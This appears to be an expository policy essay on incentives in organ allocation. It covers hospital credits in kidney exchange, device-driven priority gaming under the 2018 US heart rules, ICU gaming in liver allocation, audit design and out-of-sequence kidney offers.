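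Hiding a pair eventually leaves a hospital with fewer transplants. Suppose one version of the five-pair hospital reports a certain pair and another hides it, but they are otherwise identical. The honest version then has 20 more credits. The model limits a hospital to twice its average number of pairs, so hiding one can gain it at most nine transplants in that round. Later, whenever only the honest version has a balance of at least zero, it gets the better allocation and loses credits, while the other gets the worse allocation and gains credits. Each transplant that the honest version gains this way narrows the gap by two credits. By the time the gap closes, the honest version has gained ten transplants and is at least one ahead.

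Hajaj and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, whatever the other hospitals report. The clearinghouse also performs the most transplants possible in every round. No one-round rule can combine these properties, but this mechanism can because it penalizes hiding in later rounds. The proof holds for any compatibility graph, cycles of any length, and chains. In simulations with UNOS data, a variant that is also individually rational in every round performed about as well.

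The result depends on strong assumptions about arrivals and patience:

- A pair must match in the round when it arrives or not at all. Real pairs often wait for months, and Hajaj and colleagues could not easily extend the mechanism to them.
- The clearinghouse knows each hospital's true average. If it estimated the average from past reports, a hospital that had always withheld pairs would have a low average and lose no credits for continuing.
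- Hospitals care about their average over an unlimited future and don't mind waiting.
- In every round, a hospital has some chance of receiving a pair that it can't match itself and that only some of the largest allocations include. Without such ties, credits have nothing to buy.

The need for patience may be the hardest to satisfy. In the earlier seven-pair example, hospital A gained one transplant by hiding two pairs. If four pairs is its average, it loses 32 credits by hiding them, or 16 later transplants. That penalty is severe, but if only one transplant per round depends on credits, the hospital loses those transplants over at least 16 rounds. Hajaj and colleagues note that Canada and the United Kingdom match four times a year, and at that rate 16 rounds would take four years.

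Another weakness is that every pair earns equal credit. An O-A pair adds almost nothing to the total but earns as much as an A-O pair. Hospitals could therefore build up credits by recruiting pairs that the platform can hardly use. Agarwal and colleagues similarly criticize these rewards for ignoring what each type of pair contributes.

### Credits and scores compete for the same kidneys

Both systems can override value weights, for example when two hospitals compete for one kidney. Suppose hospitals A and B each average five pairs and start with no credits. In the first round, A receives seven pairs and B three, and both report honestly. A now has 40 credits and B has −40. In the second round, each reports five pairs, so their balances stay the same. The only undecided match is whether A's or B's O-A pair will swap with an A-O pair at a third hospital. A's candidate has the bottom survey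 score of 0.003 and B's has the top score of 1.000.

The credit mechanism chooses A's patient, whichever hospital comes first in the random order, whereas tie-breaking weights would choose B's. B's patient loses the kidney because B had few new patients in the previous round. The points system would produce the same outcome if B had already reached its minimum balance, because B would have too few points left for an underdemanded pair, which requires 0.86.

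Changing the order of objectives doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose scores come before credits, all swaps are two-way, and no two patients have the same score. Then only one set of patients can be chosen, so credits never affect the outcome and hospitals have no reason to earn them. If scores come after credits, the proof by Hajaj and colleagues still works, because it depends only on how many transplants each hospital gets. But scores can then only break ties between allocations that don't differ in how many transplants any hospital gets.

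The conflict arises because both systems rely on choosing which underdemanded patients to serve. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform can use this choice to reward hospitals with transplants without reducing the total. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, value weights also had nearly all their effect through this choice. A platform can't use one O kidney both to reward a hospital and to serve the highest-scored patient, unless that patient belongs to the hospital being rewarded.

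Points also change which patients are likely to get a transplant. A hospital that submits ten underdemanded pairs whose patients have few antibodies can now expect about 3.6 transplants, but under marginal-contribution points it could expect about half a transplant. Even its highest-scoring patients would have almost no chance unless the hospital also supplied useful donors.

A designer could limit the damage by restricting when credits count. With only eight profiles, many competing patients have equal scores, and credits can break those ties without affecting the values. The clearinghouse could also let credits decide between patients with similar scores, but not between the top profile and the bottom one. Each restriction delays the reward for reporting and weakens the incentive to report.

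### Requiring hospitals to report

A mandate avoids this conflict because it doesn't reward hospitals with priority. In the earlier three-pair pool, hospital A would have to report both its pairs, and the high-scored patient at hospital B would receive the kidney. But hospital A would get one transplant instead of two, with no compensation, so it would have a strong reason to evade the rule.

Agarwal and colleagues say the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada require participation in a single national program. Such a program may still miss pairs that are easy to match. By July 2008, the British scheme had registered 120 patients, only eight of whom had received transplants. Almost half of the registered patients had antibodies against more than 85 percent of donors, and *Foundations and principles of the Canadian living donor paired exchange program* suggests that hospitals may have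 matched the easier patients locally. NHS Blood and Transplant's rules describe which pairs "may be registered" for the scheme's quarterly matching runs.

A ban on internal exchanges could reduce the number of transplants. Agarwal and colleagues consider a hospital that can match 30 percent of its pairs internally, while a platform could match 50 percent. The hospital values each transplant at $50,000. Without a ban, it submits its pairs only if the cost per pair is below (0.5 − 0.3) × $50,000 = $10,000. With a ban, it submits them if the cost is below 0.5 × $50,000 = $25,000. Above that, it stops arranging exchanges, and three transplants are lost for every ten pairs. Hospitals might also disguise internal exchanges as direct donations or put less effort into recruiting donors.

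Merging the American platforms would add few transplants. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that one platform serving the whole market would produce 0.555 transplants per donor, compared with 0.547 for two platforms each twice NKR's size. They therefore favor letting hospitals choose among national platforms, which would also preserve competition. But if the platforms used different value weights, a hospital could send each patient to the platform where that patient ranked highest.

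Subsidies would address hospitals' costs directly without affecting anyone's priority. *Economic Evaluations of Kidney Paired Donation, ABO-Incompatible Kidney Transplantation, and Maintenance Dialysis* (2026) reports that at the Mayo Clinic, shipping a kidney cost $1,912 to $9,468 and coordination cost $5,539. Each exchange transplant saved about $100,000 compared with long-term dialysis, so an insurer could pay these costs and still save money. Agarwal and colleagues recommend subsidies alongside points because a platform doesn't produce enough transplants to offset hospitals' costs through points alone.

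### What exchanges reward now

US rules still mostly reward patients and donors. According to OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy*, Policy 13 governs the national pilot, and some of the policy's requirements apply to every US exchange program. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated*, a summary of the pilot's points, lists none for hospitals that contribute useful pairs.

NKR, the largest program, has 102 participating hospitals, according to *Transplant center practices that maximize access to living kidney transplantation* (2026). It has used a limited form of hospital credit. During the period Agarwal and colleagues studied, NKR ranked patients without donors by how many non-directed donors their hospital had supplied, minus how many such patients it had already served. NKR later began testing rewards for easy-to-match pairs. To the researchers' knowledge, these rewards were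 not based on marginal contributions.

The National Kidney Registry (NKR) also rewards donors who give early. In its voucher program, a donor gives first and the intended recipient claims a kidney later. In *Kidney Matching Tips*, NKR tells hospitals that voucher holders come before patients in ordinary pairs, and it recommends vouchers to pairs who want a shorter wait. A patient's priority therefore depends partly on whether the donor is willing to have surgery first.

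Compatible pairs are another source of O donors. According to the same advice, about 95 percent of patients in these pairs find a closely matched donor within one to three months, so their reward for joining is a better kidney. National Kidney Registry's *NKR Report 2024 Q1* (2024) credits these pairs with helping to cut the median wait for O patients from 3.4 months to 2.5.

A hospital can also be rewarded immediately, with a transplant for one of its own patients. *Novel Allocation Strategies Can Boost Kidney Exchange Programs* (2026) simulated a program in which 150 extra non-directed donors each gave a kidney to a patient at their own hospital, and that patient's paired donor could then start a national chain. This added a median of 52 exchange transplants. However, the non-directed donor's kidney never enters the national ranking.

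In Europe, researchers have proposed credits between countries. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* describes systems that set a target number of transplants for each country and carry any shortfall or surplus into the next round. One possible target is the Shapley value, the number of transplants a country adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the countries could join. If the hospitals in the three-pair pool were countries, A could perform two transplants alone, B could perform none, and together they could still perform only two, so the targets would be two for A and zero for B. If the exchange chose B's patient because that patient had a higher score, each country would get one transplant and A would carry a credit of one into the next round. The exchange could follow the scores now, but honoring A's credit might mean passing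 over a high-scored patient later.

The current Scandinavian and southern European exchanges use small international cycles. If future programs allow longer ones, countries could withhold capacity as well as pairs. According to *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters*, a country could understate how many consecutive transplants it can handle in an international cycle, or how many times a cycle may enter its territory. The paper proposes a rule that removes the incentive to misstate these limits. In simulations, the rule achieved 72 percent of the transplants possible with a merged pool and honest reports.

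## Misreporting a patient's condition to gain priority

Points and credits reward a hospital for the pairs it reports, while value weights give priority to patients with particular characteristics, so somebody may gain by misreporting those characteristics. In the earlier large pool ranked by survey scores, one false answer about past drinking could raise a young O-B patient's chance of a kidney from zero to 8/9 if the patient drank frequently and did not have cancer.

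Let Δp be the increase in the patient's chance of a transplant, V the worth of a transplant to whoever makes the decision, and c the cost of the change, including any harm to the patient. Misreporting pays if

$$\Delta p \times V > c.$$

Giving a false answer has almost no downside, but an unneeded medical device can injure the patient. The best evidence on how hospitals respond to priority rules comes from the allocation of deceased-donor hearts and livers, because priority for these organs has depended partly on treatments that doctors choose.

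### Cutoffs and continuous scores

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a general model of this problem. One player, Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and can change those features at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

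One example in "Strategic Classification" is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which parents can increase by buying books that nobody reads. The cost of gaming is the price of the extra books. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues prove that a single cutoff on the cost scale is the best rule for the decision-maker, called Jury. To allow for gaming, Jury sets the cutoff above the level it cares about, by the amount people would pay to cross it.

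Jury can accept any number of people, but an organ allocator has a fixed supply, so each patient who crosses a cutoff lowers the others' chances. Suppose 100 patients have true severities spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 30 hearts are available. Patients with a recorded severity of 6 or more form a top tier and draw lots for the hearts. Doctors can raise a patient's recorded severity with unneeded treatment, and each added point does as much harm as losing a quarter of a transplant.

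If everyone is honest, the top tier has 40 patients, each with a 75 percent chance of a heart. A patient at severity 5 can join by adding one point, which loses 0.25 in utility and gains 0.75. As more patients join, the chance of a heart falls, until everyone down to severity 4 has joined. The tier then has 60 patients with a 50 percent chance each, so a patient at severity 4 gains 0.5 by joining and loses 0.5 by adding the two points needed. Ten of the 30 hearts now go to patients below the intended cutoff.

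The designer could follow Hardt and colleagues and raise the cutoff to 9. A patient at severity 6 is just willing to accept a burden of 0.75 to gain the three points needed, and nobody below 6 is willing to accept the burden of reaching 9. All 30 hearts go to the intended patients again, but 30 of these patients have to undergo unneeded treatment to prove that they are ill.

A continuous score can avoid both problems if a patient's chance of a heart rises gradually with severity. Suppose each point of severity adds 6 percentage points to that chance, so a patient at severity 10 has a 60 percent chance. Adding a point still loses 0.25 but now gains only 0.06, so nobody has a reason to alter the score.

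| Rule | Hearts to patients at severity 6 or more | Patients who alter their severity | Total harm, in transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 6, all honest | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff at 6, with gaming | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Cutoff at 9, with gaming | 30 | 30 | 11.25 |
| Chance rises by 6 points per level | 19.2 | 0 | 0 |

The gradual rule sends almost as many hearts to the sickest patients as the gamed cutoff does, without the unneeded treatment. The higher cutoff sends them ten more hearts than the gamed cutoff but adds harm equal to 6.25 transplants, so it is worthwhile only if moving a heart to a sicker patient adds, on average, more than 0.625 of the value of a transplant.

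The gradual rule works here because altering severity does substantial harm. If adding one point did harm equal to only 0.02 of a transplant, every patient would gain by adding it. If chances also depended on relative severity, they would be unchanged once every patient had added a point, and the total harm would equal two transplants.

### Balloon pumps and the 2018 heart rules

In October 2018, the US heart program replaced its three levels of urgency with six, from status 1 (most urgent) to status 6. A patient's status depends heavily on the device that supports the heart. The new rules gave status 2 to patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a catheter device that inflates and deflates in the body's main artery to help the heart pump. Patients with a durable left ventricular assist device, an implanted long-term pump, got only status 4. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation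 Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting opportunity to gain priority the "device game".

Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of patients supported by a balloon pump until they received a heart rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent after the change. These figures come from *Intra-Aortic Balloon Pump Bridging to Heart Transplantation* (Huckaby, Seese and colleagues, 2020), a study of adults who received hearts between 2013 and 2019, including 1,342 supported by the pump. After the change, pump patients spent 15 days on the waiting list instead of 35, and their chance of surviving until a transplant rose from 76.4 to 89.8 percent. Huckaby and colleagues concluded that the pump appeared to be an effective way to support patients, and did not accuse hospitals of gaming.

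The increase also overstates the change in treatment, because the study counted only patients who received hearts. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates have pumps and there are 50 hearts. If the program ignores pumps, about 10 percent of recipients will have one. If it serves pump patients first, 20 percent will, even though doctors treated the candidates the same way in both cases.

*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) avoids this problem by counting patients admitted to intensive care with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart is too weak to supply the body. At seven US transplant centers, the share who received a balloon pump or another temporary device rose from 25.4 to 42.6 percent after the new rules. At seven comparison units, in Canada or in US hospitals without transplant programs, the share was almost unchanged, at 24.5 percent before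 and 24.1 percent after. A general change in medical practice should have appeared in both groups. The study included only 384 admissions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Practice changes at US transplant centers* (2020) found a similar pattern in waiting-list registrations. Hospitals listed more patients with balloon pumps than expected, and fewer on inotropes (drugs that strengthen the heartbeat). They also requested more exceptions to the rules.

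Carmack (2023) recounts in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* that commenters warned the OPTN in 2016 that hospitals would use the pump to raise patients' status, since it is easier to insert than other devices. The heart committee tightened the criteria in response, but pump patients still made up about 45 percent of new status 2 listings. Their death rate on the waiting list was closer to that of status 3 patients.

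The committee then proposed that doctors try inotropes before using a pump. It checked 2,206 earlier pump registrations against this test and found that between 65 and 83 percent would have failed, depending on which records it used. The old rules didn't require hospitals to try inotropes first or to report them on the status 2 form, so this result doesn't prove that that many pumps were unnecessary.

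Under the new rule, a hospital must show that inotropes failed to stabilize the patient in the seven days before it inserted the pump. Within a single 24-hour period, the patient's blood pressure and heart output must have been below set limits, and the pressure in the lungs' small vessels must have been above a set limit. Emergencies have a separate route. To keep status 2, the hospital must show every 14 days that the patient still can't manage without the pump.

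The committee applied the same test to other pumps that doctors insert through a blood vessel, so that hospitals couldn't just switch devices. It left out devices that require major surgery because it considered them too invasive for hospitals to misuse in this way. In the decision rule, their cost c is already high.

The board approved the change in December 2023. After delays in federal review of the new data forms, OPTN (2025) gave September 17, 2025 as the starting date. By then, almost seven years had passed since the 2018 rules took effect, and hospitals had adopted newer devices. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support* (2026) found a large increase between 2019 and 2024 in the use of the Impella, a small pump that doctors insert through an artery. Survival 90 days after a transplant stayed at about 95 percent.

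### Listing early to collect waiting time

Among patients with the same status, the heart rules favor those who have waited longer. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a hospital can exploit this by listing patients before they medically need a transplant. Early listing requires no false statement or risky device, so it has almost no downside, and even a slight gain in priority can justify it.

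Early listing harms patients who become ill suddenly. Anagnostides and colleagues examined US adults in the most urgent category from 2010 to 2024. Among those who died waiting, 6.5 percent died within three days of listing and 13.7 percent within seven. The median time to death was 36 days, and the median time to transplant was 26. These medians come from different groups, so the ten-day difference isn't any one patient's safety margin. The data also combine the old top category with the narrower one that replaced it in 2018, and they don't show how often hospitals list patients early.

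A designer can reduce the incentive to misreport by counting waiting time from a verifiable medical event, or by restarting the count when a patient's status changes. Ignoring waiting time when setting priority would be the surest way, but patients who have waited for years may consider that unfair.

### Intensive care and livers

Before March 2002, American liver patients in intensive care had priority over all others in their area, however ill the others were. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, used the end of this rule to look for gaming. The new rules ignored intensive care and waiting time and ranked patients by the MELD score, which uses three blood tests to predict the risk of death.

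Snyder compared 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 percent. Recipients' average MELD score at transplant rose from 18.3 to 20.0, so the drop was not due to healthier patients.

The country is divided into organ procurement areas, and a liver usually goes first to patients in the area where it becomes available. Of the 50 areas in the study, 23 had only one liver transplant center. If hospitals had used intensive care to move their patients ahead of other hospitals' patients, its use should have fallen most in areas with several centers.

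| Area | Recipients from intensive care, before | After | Their average MELD score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transplant center | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Several centers | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

The results match this prediction. Before the change, the intensive care patients who received transplants were also healthier in areas with several centers than in areas with only one. This difference disappeared afterward. Snyder recounts a notorious case in Chicago, where the press reported that some "intensive care" patients at the University of Illinois spent weekends at home. Medicare fined the university $2 million.

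Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2024), in *Rationing through Classification*, explain how competition can encourage hospitals to overstate how ill their patients are. A hospital that upgrades a less ill patient may push that patient ahead of sicker patients, both its own and other hospitals'. The harm falls entirely on its own patients if it is the only hospital in the area, but mostly on other hospitals' patients if it is one of six.

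Yet Snyder found no sign that the sickest patients lost out overall. If gaming had diverted livers to healthier patients, the average severity of recipients should have risen more after the change in areas with more centers. The estimated difference per extra center was −0.05 MELD points, and the data make a difference above 0.66 points unlikely. Snyder attributes this to each competing hospital moving its own sickest patients into intensive care, so that their efforts canceled out. As in the example where everyone adds a point, the order stayed roughly the same and the harm was the unneeded care. Averages can still hide unfairness to some patients, such as those at a hospital that followed the rules.

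### Correcting a crude rule or gaming it

Anagnostides and colleagues also present the clinicians' view that six tiers are a rough guide to urgency, and that an experienced doctor may see danger signs the rules leave out. A doctor who uses a pump to raise such a patient's status may be correcting for that omission.

The tiers do fit some patients badly. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* studied people with congenital heart disease or with unusually stiff or thickened heart muscle, who generally don't benefit from the treatments that earn a high status. Most joined the list at status 4 but tended to have status 2 by the time of their transplant. They appear to have moved up more through balloon pumps than through the exceptions that the rules provide for them. Patients with stiff hearts or congenital disease received transplants at higher rates than before, with no worse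 short-term results. This looks like a correction for the tiers' poor fit, but some patients may have needed an invasive device to move up.

Low death rates among pump patients could mean that hospitals gave pumps to people who weren't very ill, or that the pumps worked, as some commenters told the OPTN. Status 2 patients also spend little time at risk of dying on the list. Their median wait was six days in a study Carmack cites. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found fewer deaths and less deterioration among high-urgency patients after 2018, and suggests that better devices may have kept alive people who would once have become too ill for a transplant.

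The comparison between intensive care units shows that priority changed treatment, but it also leaves open how many pumps were used without a medical reason. Doctors at hospitals without transplant programs have no status to correct or game, so both explanations predict the same result.

Measurements of severity taken before the treatment would be more informative. The upgrades look like corrections if the patients whom doctors upgraded were already in more danger than those left at a lower status, and like gaming if they were no worse off. Snyder could make a version of this comparison because the blood tests behind the MELD score measured illness regardless of where the patient was.

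Correction should also depend on the patient's condition, not on how many rival hospitals are nearby. Independent doctors could review a random sample of cases without knowing the effect on status, and say whether they would have used the pump. If pump use falls sharply under the September 2025 rule and patients do no worse, many of the pumps probably served mainly to raise priority.

### Features that are hard to alter

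Anagnostides and colleagues recommend basing urgency more on features that hospitals can't easily manipulate. Liver allocation shows that this can work. When blood tests replaced a hospital's choice of ward as a measure of urgency, the share of recipients from intensive care nearly halved.

A patient who truly needs a pump is in danger, and a score that ignores the pump may not reflect that danger. The OPTN's committee considered moving all pump patients to status 3 but decided that this would be unfair to those for whom the pump was the best treatment. It compromised by keeping the device as a criterion and requiring evidence that the patient needed it.

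Producing such evidence can harm patients. Some develop dangerous heart rhythms on inotropes, so after public comment the committee let them keep status 2 without trying the drugs again. It also declined to specify how long doctors must try the drugs first. This lets doctors use their medical judgment, but it also lets them try the drugs briefly, mainly to meet the requirement.

Even priority scores based on blood tests can be open to gaming. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* describes how the MELD score handles creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Dialysis lowers creatinine artificially, so the score uses a fixed value of 4.0 mg/dl for anyone who has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week. A patient with a measured value of 2.0 is therefore assigned 4.0 after the second session. The rule corrects the distortion, but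 it also makes priority depend on a treatment again.

### Gradual priority in place of tiers

Lung allocation in the United States already uses a continuous score, which adds up points for several attributes. The OPTN had planned one for hearts but has postponed this work to deal with organs that go to patients out of sequence, according to the heart chapter of the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. The chapter also warns that statuses 2 and 4 are starting to show the same problems as the categories they replaced.

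Anagnostides and colleagues expect continuous scores to reduce the effect of tier boundaries, but not to end manipulation. How much they help depends on how the program uses them. If it gives 30 hearts to the 30 patients with the highest scores, there is still a sharp cutoff after the thirtieth. In practice, nobody knows exactly when a heart will arrive or who else will be waiting, so a small change in score usually changes a patient's chances only slightly. But a continuous score lets every patient gain from a small exaggeration, whereas under tiers only those near a boundary can.

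Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer propose keeping the tiers but limiting the advantage they give. The program reserves a fixed share of organs for patients who receive a treatment and leaves the rest for patients who don't. Suppose there are 30 organs for 40 seriously ill patients, who benefit from the treatment, and 60 less ill patients, whom it harms. A less ill patient can expect to live 10 years with an organ, 7 years with neither an organ nor the treatment, and 5 years with the treatment but no organ.

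If treated patients have absolute priority, 35 of the less ill will choose the treatment. Each of the 75 treated patients then has a 40 percent chance of receiving an organ, which gives a less ill patient 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7 years, the same as staying untreated. The seriously ill receive only 16 of the 30 organs.

Now suppose the program reserves 20 organs for treated patients. If only the seriously ill choose treatment, each has a 50 percent chance of receiving an organ, and each less ill patient has a one in six chance. A less ill patient can expect 7.5 years with or without treatment, so has no reason to choose it. The seriously ill receive 20 organs instead of 16, and the less ill also live longer on average than they would if treated patients had absolute priority.

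Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer prove that when patients decide for themselves, the best policy is to raise the reserved share only until less ill patients are just about to copy the treatment. When a few hospitals decide for many patients, the program can usually reserve more, because each hospital bears more of the crowding it causes. But the program then deliberately lets some organs go to less ill patients. In the example, ten of them receive organs this way, which may be hard to defend to a seriously ill patient who doesn't get one.

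### Random audits

Anagnostides and colleagues also suggest random audits, with a penalty if a medical board finds that a patient's condition didn't justify the device. The necessary audit rate follows from the decision rule. Let a be the probability that an audit catches a false or unjustified case. A hospital that is caught loses the extra chance of a transplant, worth ΔpV, and pays a penalty F. Misreporting then yields

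$$(1-a)\,\Delta p V - aF - c,$$

which is no longer positive once

$$a \ge \frac{\Delta p V - c}{\Delta p V + F}.$$

Suppose the extra chance is worth 0.5 of a transplant and the burden of altering the case is equivalent to losing 0.1 of a transplant. If those caught lose only the extra priority, audits must catch 80 percent of misreported cases to deter misreporting. Adding a penalty worth 1.5 transplants lowers this to 20 percent. If reviewers recognize only half of the unjustified devices they examine, the program must audit 40 percent of cases to catch 20 percent of the misreported ones.

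*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives the same rule for a more general model in which people can also improve honestly. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential for 0.6 or fake a report of their assets for 0.2. Faking saves 0.4, and an applicant who is caught loses 2 in total, so a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The applicant fakes the report if the chance is 5 percent and earns the credential if it is 40 percent. In transplantation, a patient has no honest way to become more urgent, so the alternative to misreporting is to report the case as it is.

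Audits let a program keep a useful feature that it might otherwise drop, but reviewers make mistakes. Suppose hospitals list 1,000 patients with justified pumps, the program audits 20 percent of them, and reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of the audited cases. Ten patients lose priority they deserved. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best amount of auditing is just enough to deter gaming, because any more only adds false accusations.

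A program can deter the same behavior with frequent audits and mild penalties or with rare audits and severe ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organization that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, whereas a planner concerned with everyone's welfare prefers mild penalties and frequent audits. In transplantation, penalizing the hospital is fairer than removing the patient from the list, because the patient may not have chosen the device.

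Audits must also cover every easy route to a higher status. If the program checks only balloon pumps, hospitals can switch to an Impella. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing what to audit is NP-hard when inspections are limited and many routes overlap. With only a few routes, as with heart devices, a computer can find the best plan exactly. Even the best plan may leave some gaming, because a single audit rate may not deter hospitals that would lose little if caught, and raising the rate for everyone could cost more than it saves.

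### Models trained to expect manipulation

A model trained on past records could give pumps too much weight. Before 2018, a pump was a sign of serious illness, but it becomes a weaker sign if hospitals then start using pumps for less ill patients. The simplest response is to retrain the model on newer data. Anagnostides and colleagues note that repeated retraining stabilizes under certain assumptions, but hospitals can meanwhile switch to another feature.

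Hardt and colleagues instead train the classifier to account for how people will respond to it. Their algorithm takes past cases and an estimate of what each change would cost, predicts who would cross each possible cutoff, and chooses the cutoff with the fewest errors after everyone has responded. They tested it on spam in a Brazilian social network, where spammers lose revenue if they remove harmful links to avoid detection. The algorithm outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were approximate.

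The method is fast for costs like those of the extra books, but Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is also intractable, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe are different are in fact the same.

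A more practical difficulty is that a transplant program would need to know how much harm a hospital is willing to do to a patient to gain priority, which probably varies between hospitals. If the program assumes too little gaming, less ill patients will clear the cutoff. If it assumes too much, seriously ill patients will fall below the cutoff when their doctors report their condition honestly and don't add any treatment.

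## Refusing or bypassing the allocator's decision

Honest reports don't guarantee the intended allocation, because people still have to carry it out. A value weight can put a patient first in line, but a procurement organization has to make the offer and a hospital has to accept it, and either can depart from the allocator's decision.

### Kidneys that skip the list

A procurement organization should offer a deceased donor's kidney to hospitals in the order of the computed list, which ranks patients mainly by waiting time. In out-of-sequence allocation, it departs from that order and offers the kidney to a hospital it expects to accept. That hospital can choose any of its patients, and the hospitals that were skipped may never learn about the kidney. According to OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, such allocations generally violate national policy.

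The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reports that Corey Field was tenth in line for a liver in 2023 when the system passed him over. He died two months later. His doctors, who might have turned the liver down, never had the chance to decide.

About 2 percent of deceased-donor kidney transplants were out of sequence in 2020. For 2023, Anagnostides and colleagues cite 18 percent, while *Health Equity*, the law firm Hooper Lundy's summary of what appears to be the same study, gives 16 percent, or 2,927 transplants. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) also searched free-text notes for phrases such as "open offer". Its counts for 2023 add up to 3,489, and for 2024 it found 4,595, or 22.6 percent.

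Across all organs, the share was 19 percent in 2024, according to *Systemic Issues Plague Life Saving Organ Transplant Program* by the GAO, Congress's auditor. In August 2025, the federal government tightened its oversight and launched a public dashboard of possible violations. The dashboard showed 15.2 percent for June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. Anagnostides and colleagues cite 9 percent by early 2026. At its April 2026 board meeting, the OPTN (2026) reported a decline since 2025 but gave no percentage.

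Some of this decline could reflect a change in how organizations record their offers. Yu and colleagues describe "ranked open offers", in which hospitals enter ordinary refusals for every patient ranked above the one who gets the kidney, so the records show no bypass. A working group has drafted a stricter definition of an offer, which the OPTN (2026) discussed in January. An offer would count only if the organization sent it electronically, with a time stamp, for a specific patient.

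### Whether skipping patients saves organs

The case for discretion is that organs deteriorate while hospitals consider them. Ashlagi and Roth, in *Out of Sequence Offers*, point out that efficiency sometimes requires improving the odds of reaching a patient who will accept in time. The delays grew after a 2021 rule changed the areas within which hospitals share kidneys. Cron (2023), in *Increased volume of organ offers*, found that the median hospital's monthly offers rose from 115 to 195, with no significant increase in transplants. Around the same time, regulators began holding procurement organizations accountable for how many of the organs they recover are transplanted.

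To see what skipping can achieve, suppose a kidney will stay usable for 12 more hours and each offer takes an hour. Each hospital near the top of the list has a 5 percent chance of accepting, while one hospital far down the list has an 80 percent chance.

| Strategy | Kidney goes to a patient near the top | Kidney goes to the willing hospital | Kidney is wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the list for all 12 hours | 46% | 0% | 54% |
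| Call the willing hospital first | 9% | 80% | 11% |
| Call the willing hospital in the last hour | 43% | 46% | 11% |

Calling the willing hospital prevents most of the waste, and calling it late prevents as much as calling it early. Either way, the kidney goes unused only if that hospital and 11 others all refuse, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95¹¹, or 11 percent. Calling early mainly takes kidneys away from the patients the allocator ranked highest.

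Deterioration could justify calling early. If the willing hospital's chance of accepting fell to 60 percent by the last hour, a late call would waste 23 percent of kidneys.

Procurement organizations have been leaving the list much earlier. Yu and colleagues found that, among kidneys allocated out of sequence, the median position at which organizations left the list fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. By a common definition, a kidney is hard to place only once it has reached position 100.

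To test whether poor organ quality explained these decisions, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. The donor's age and illnesses couldn't explain why only one of the two was placed out of sequence. The in-sequence kidney typically went to the ninth patient on the list. Only 14 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to the hospital that had accepted the in-sequence one, even though that hospital had shown it was willing to use the donor's organs. Survival of patients and kidneys didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

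This is good evidence against donor quality as the general explanation, but an injury can affect just one kidney, and the national data don't record this. Also, a hospital that has taken one risky kidney may not want a second.

The same comparison shows that skipping weakens the allocator's priorities. Among recipients who had started dialysis, the median time on dialysis was 2.7 years for the out-of-sequence group and 4.7 years for the in-sequence group. Much of this gap results directly from moving down a list that ranks people mainly by waiting time. Out-of-sequence recipients were also more likely to have private insurance (29 percent against 23 percent), which doesn't raise a patient's rank.

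Evidence on discarded kidneys doesn't show whether skipping saves organs. According to SRTR, the share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose from 26.6 percent in 2022 to 27.9 percent in 2023, while out-of-sequence allocation grew quickly. But procurement organizations were also recovering more lower-quality kidneys, and the share might have been higher without the skipping.

Out-of-sequence transplants have recently become less common, with no visible increase in wasted kidneys. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the years before and after November 2024. The out-of-sequence share of kidney transplants fell from 20.2 to 16.8 percent, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7 to 72.0 percent. Among the lowest-quality kidneys, where skipping is easiest to defend,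 the out-of-sequence share stayed at about 30 percent, so organizations cut back mostly on better kidneys. However, the OPTN had also changed how it scores kidney quality, and He and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effects of the policy changes.

Few people want to abolish the fast route. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who co-wrote the paired-kidney study, told the medical news site HCPLive there was little debate that some rescue pathway is needed (*Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, 2026). Anagnostides and colleagues recommend that fixed conditions, such as hours since recovery, trigger the pathway instead of an organization's judgment.

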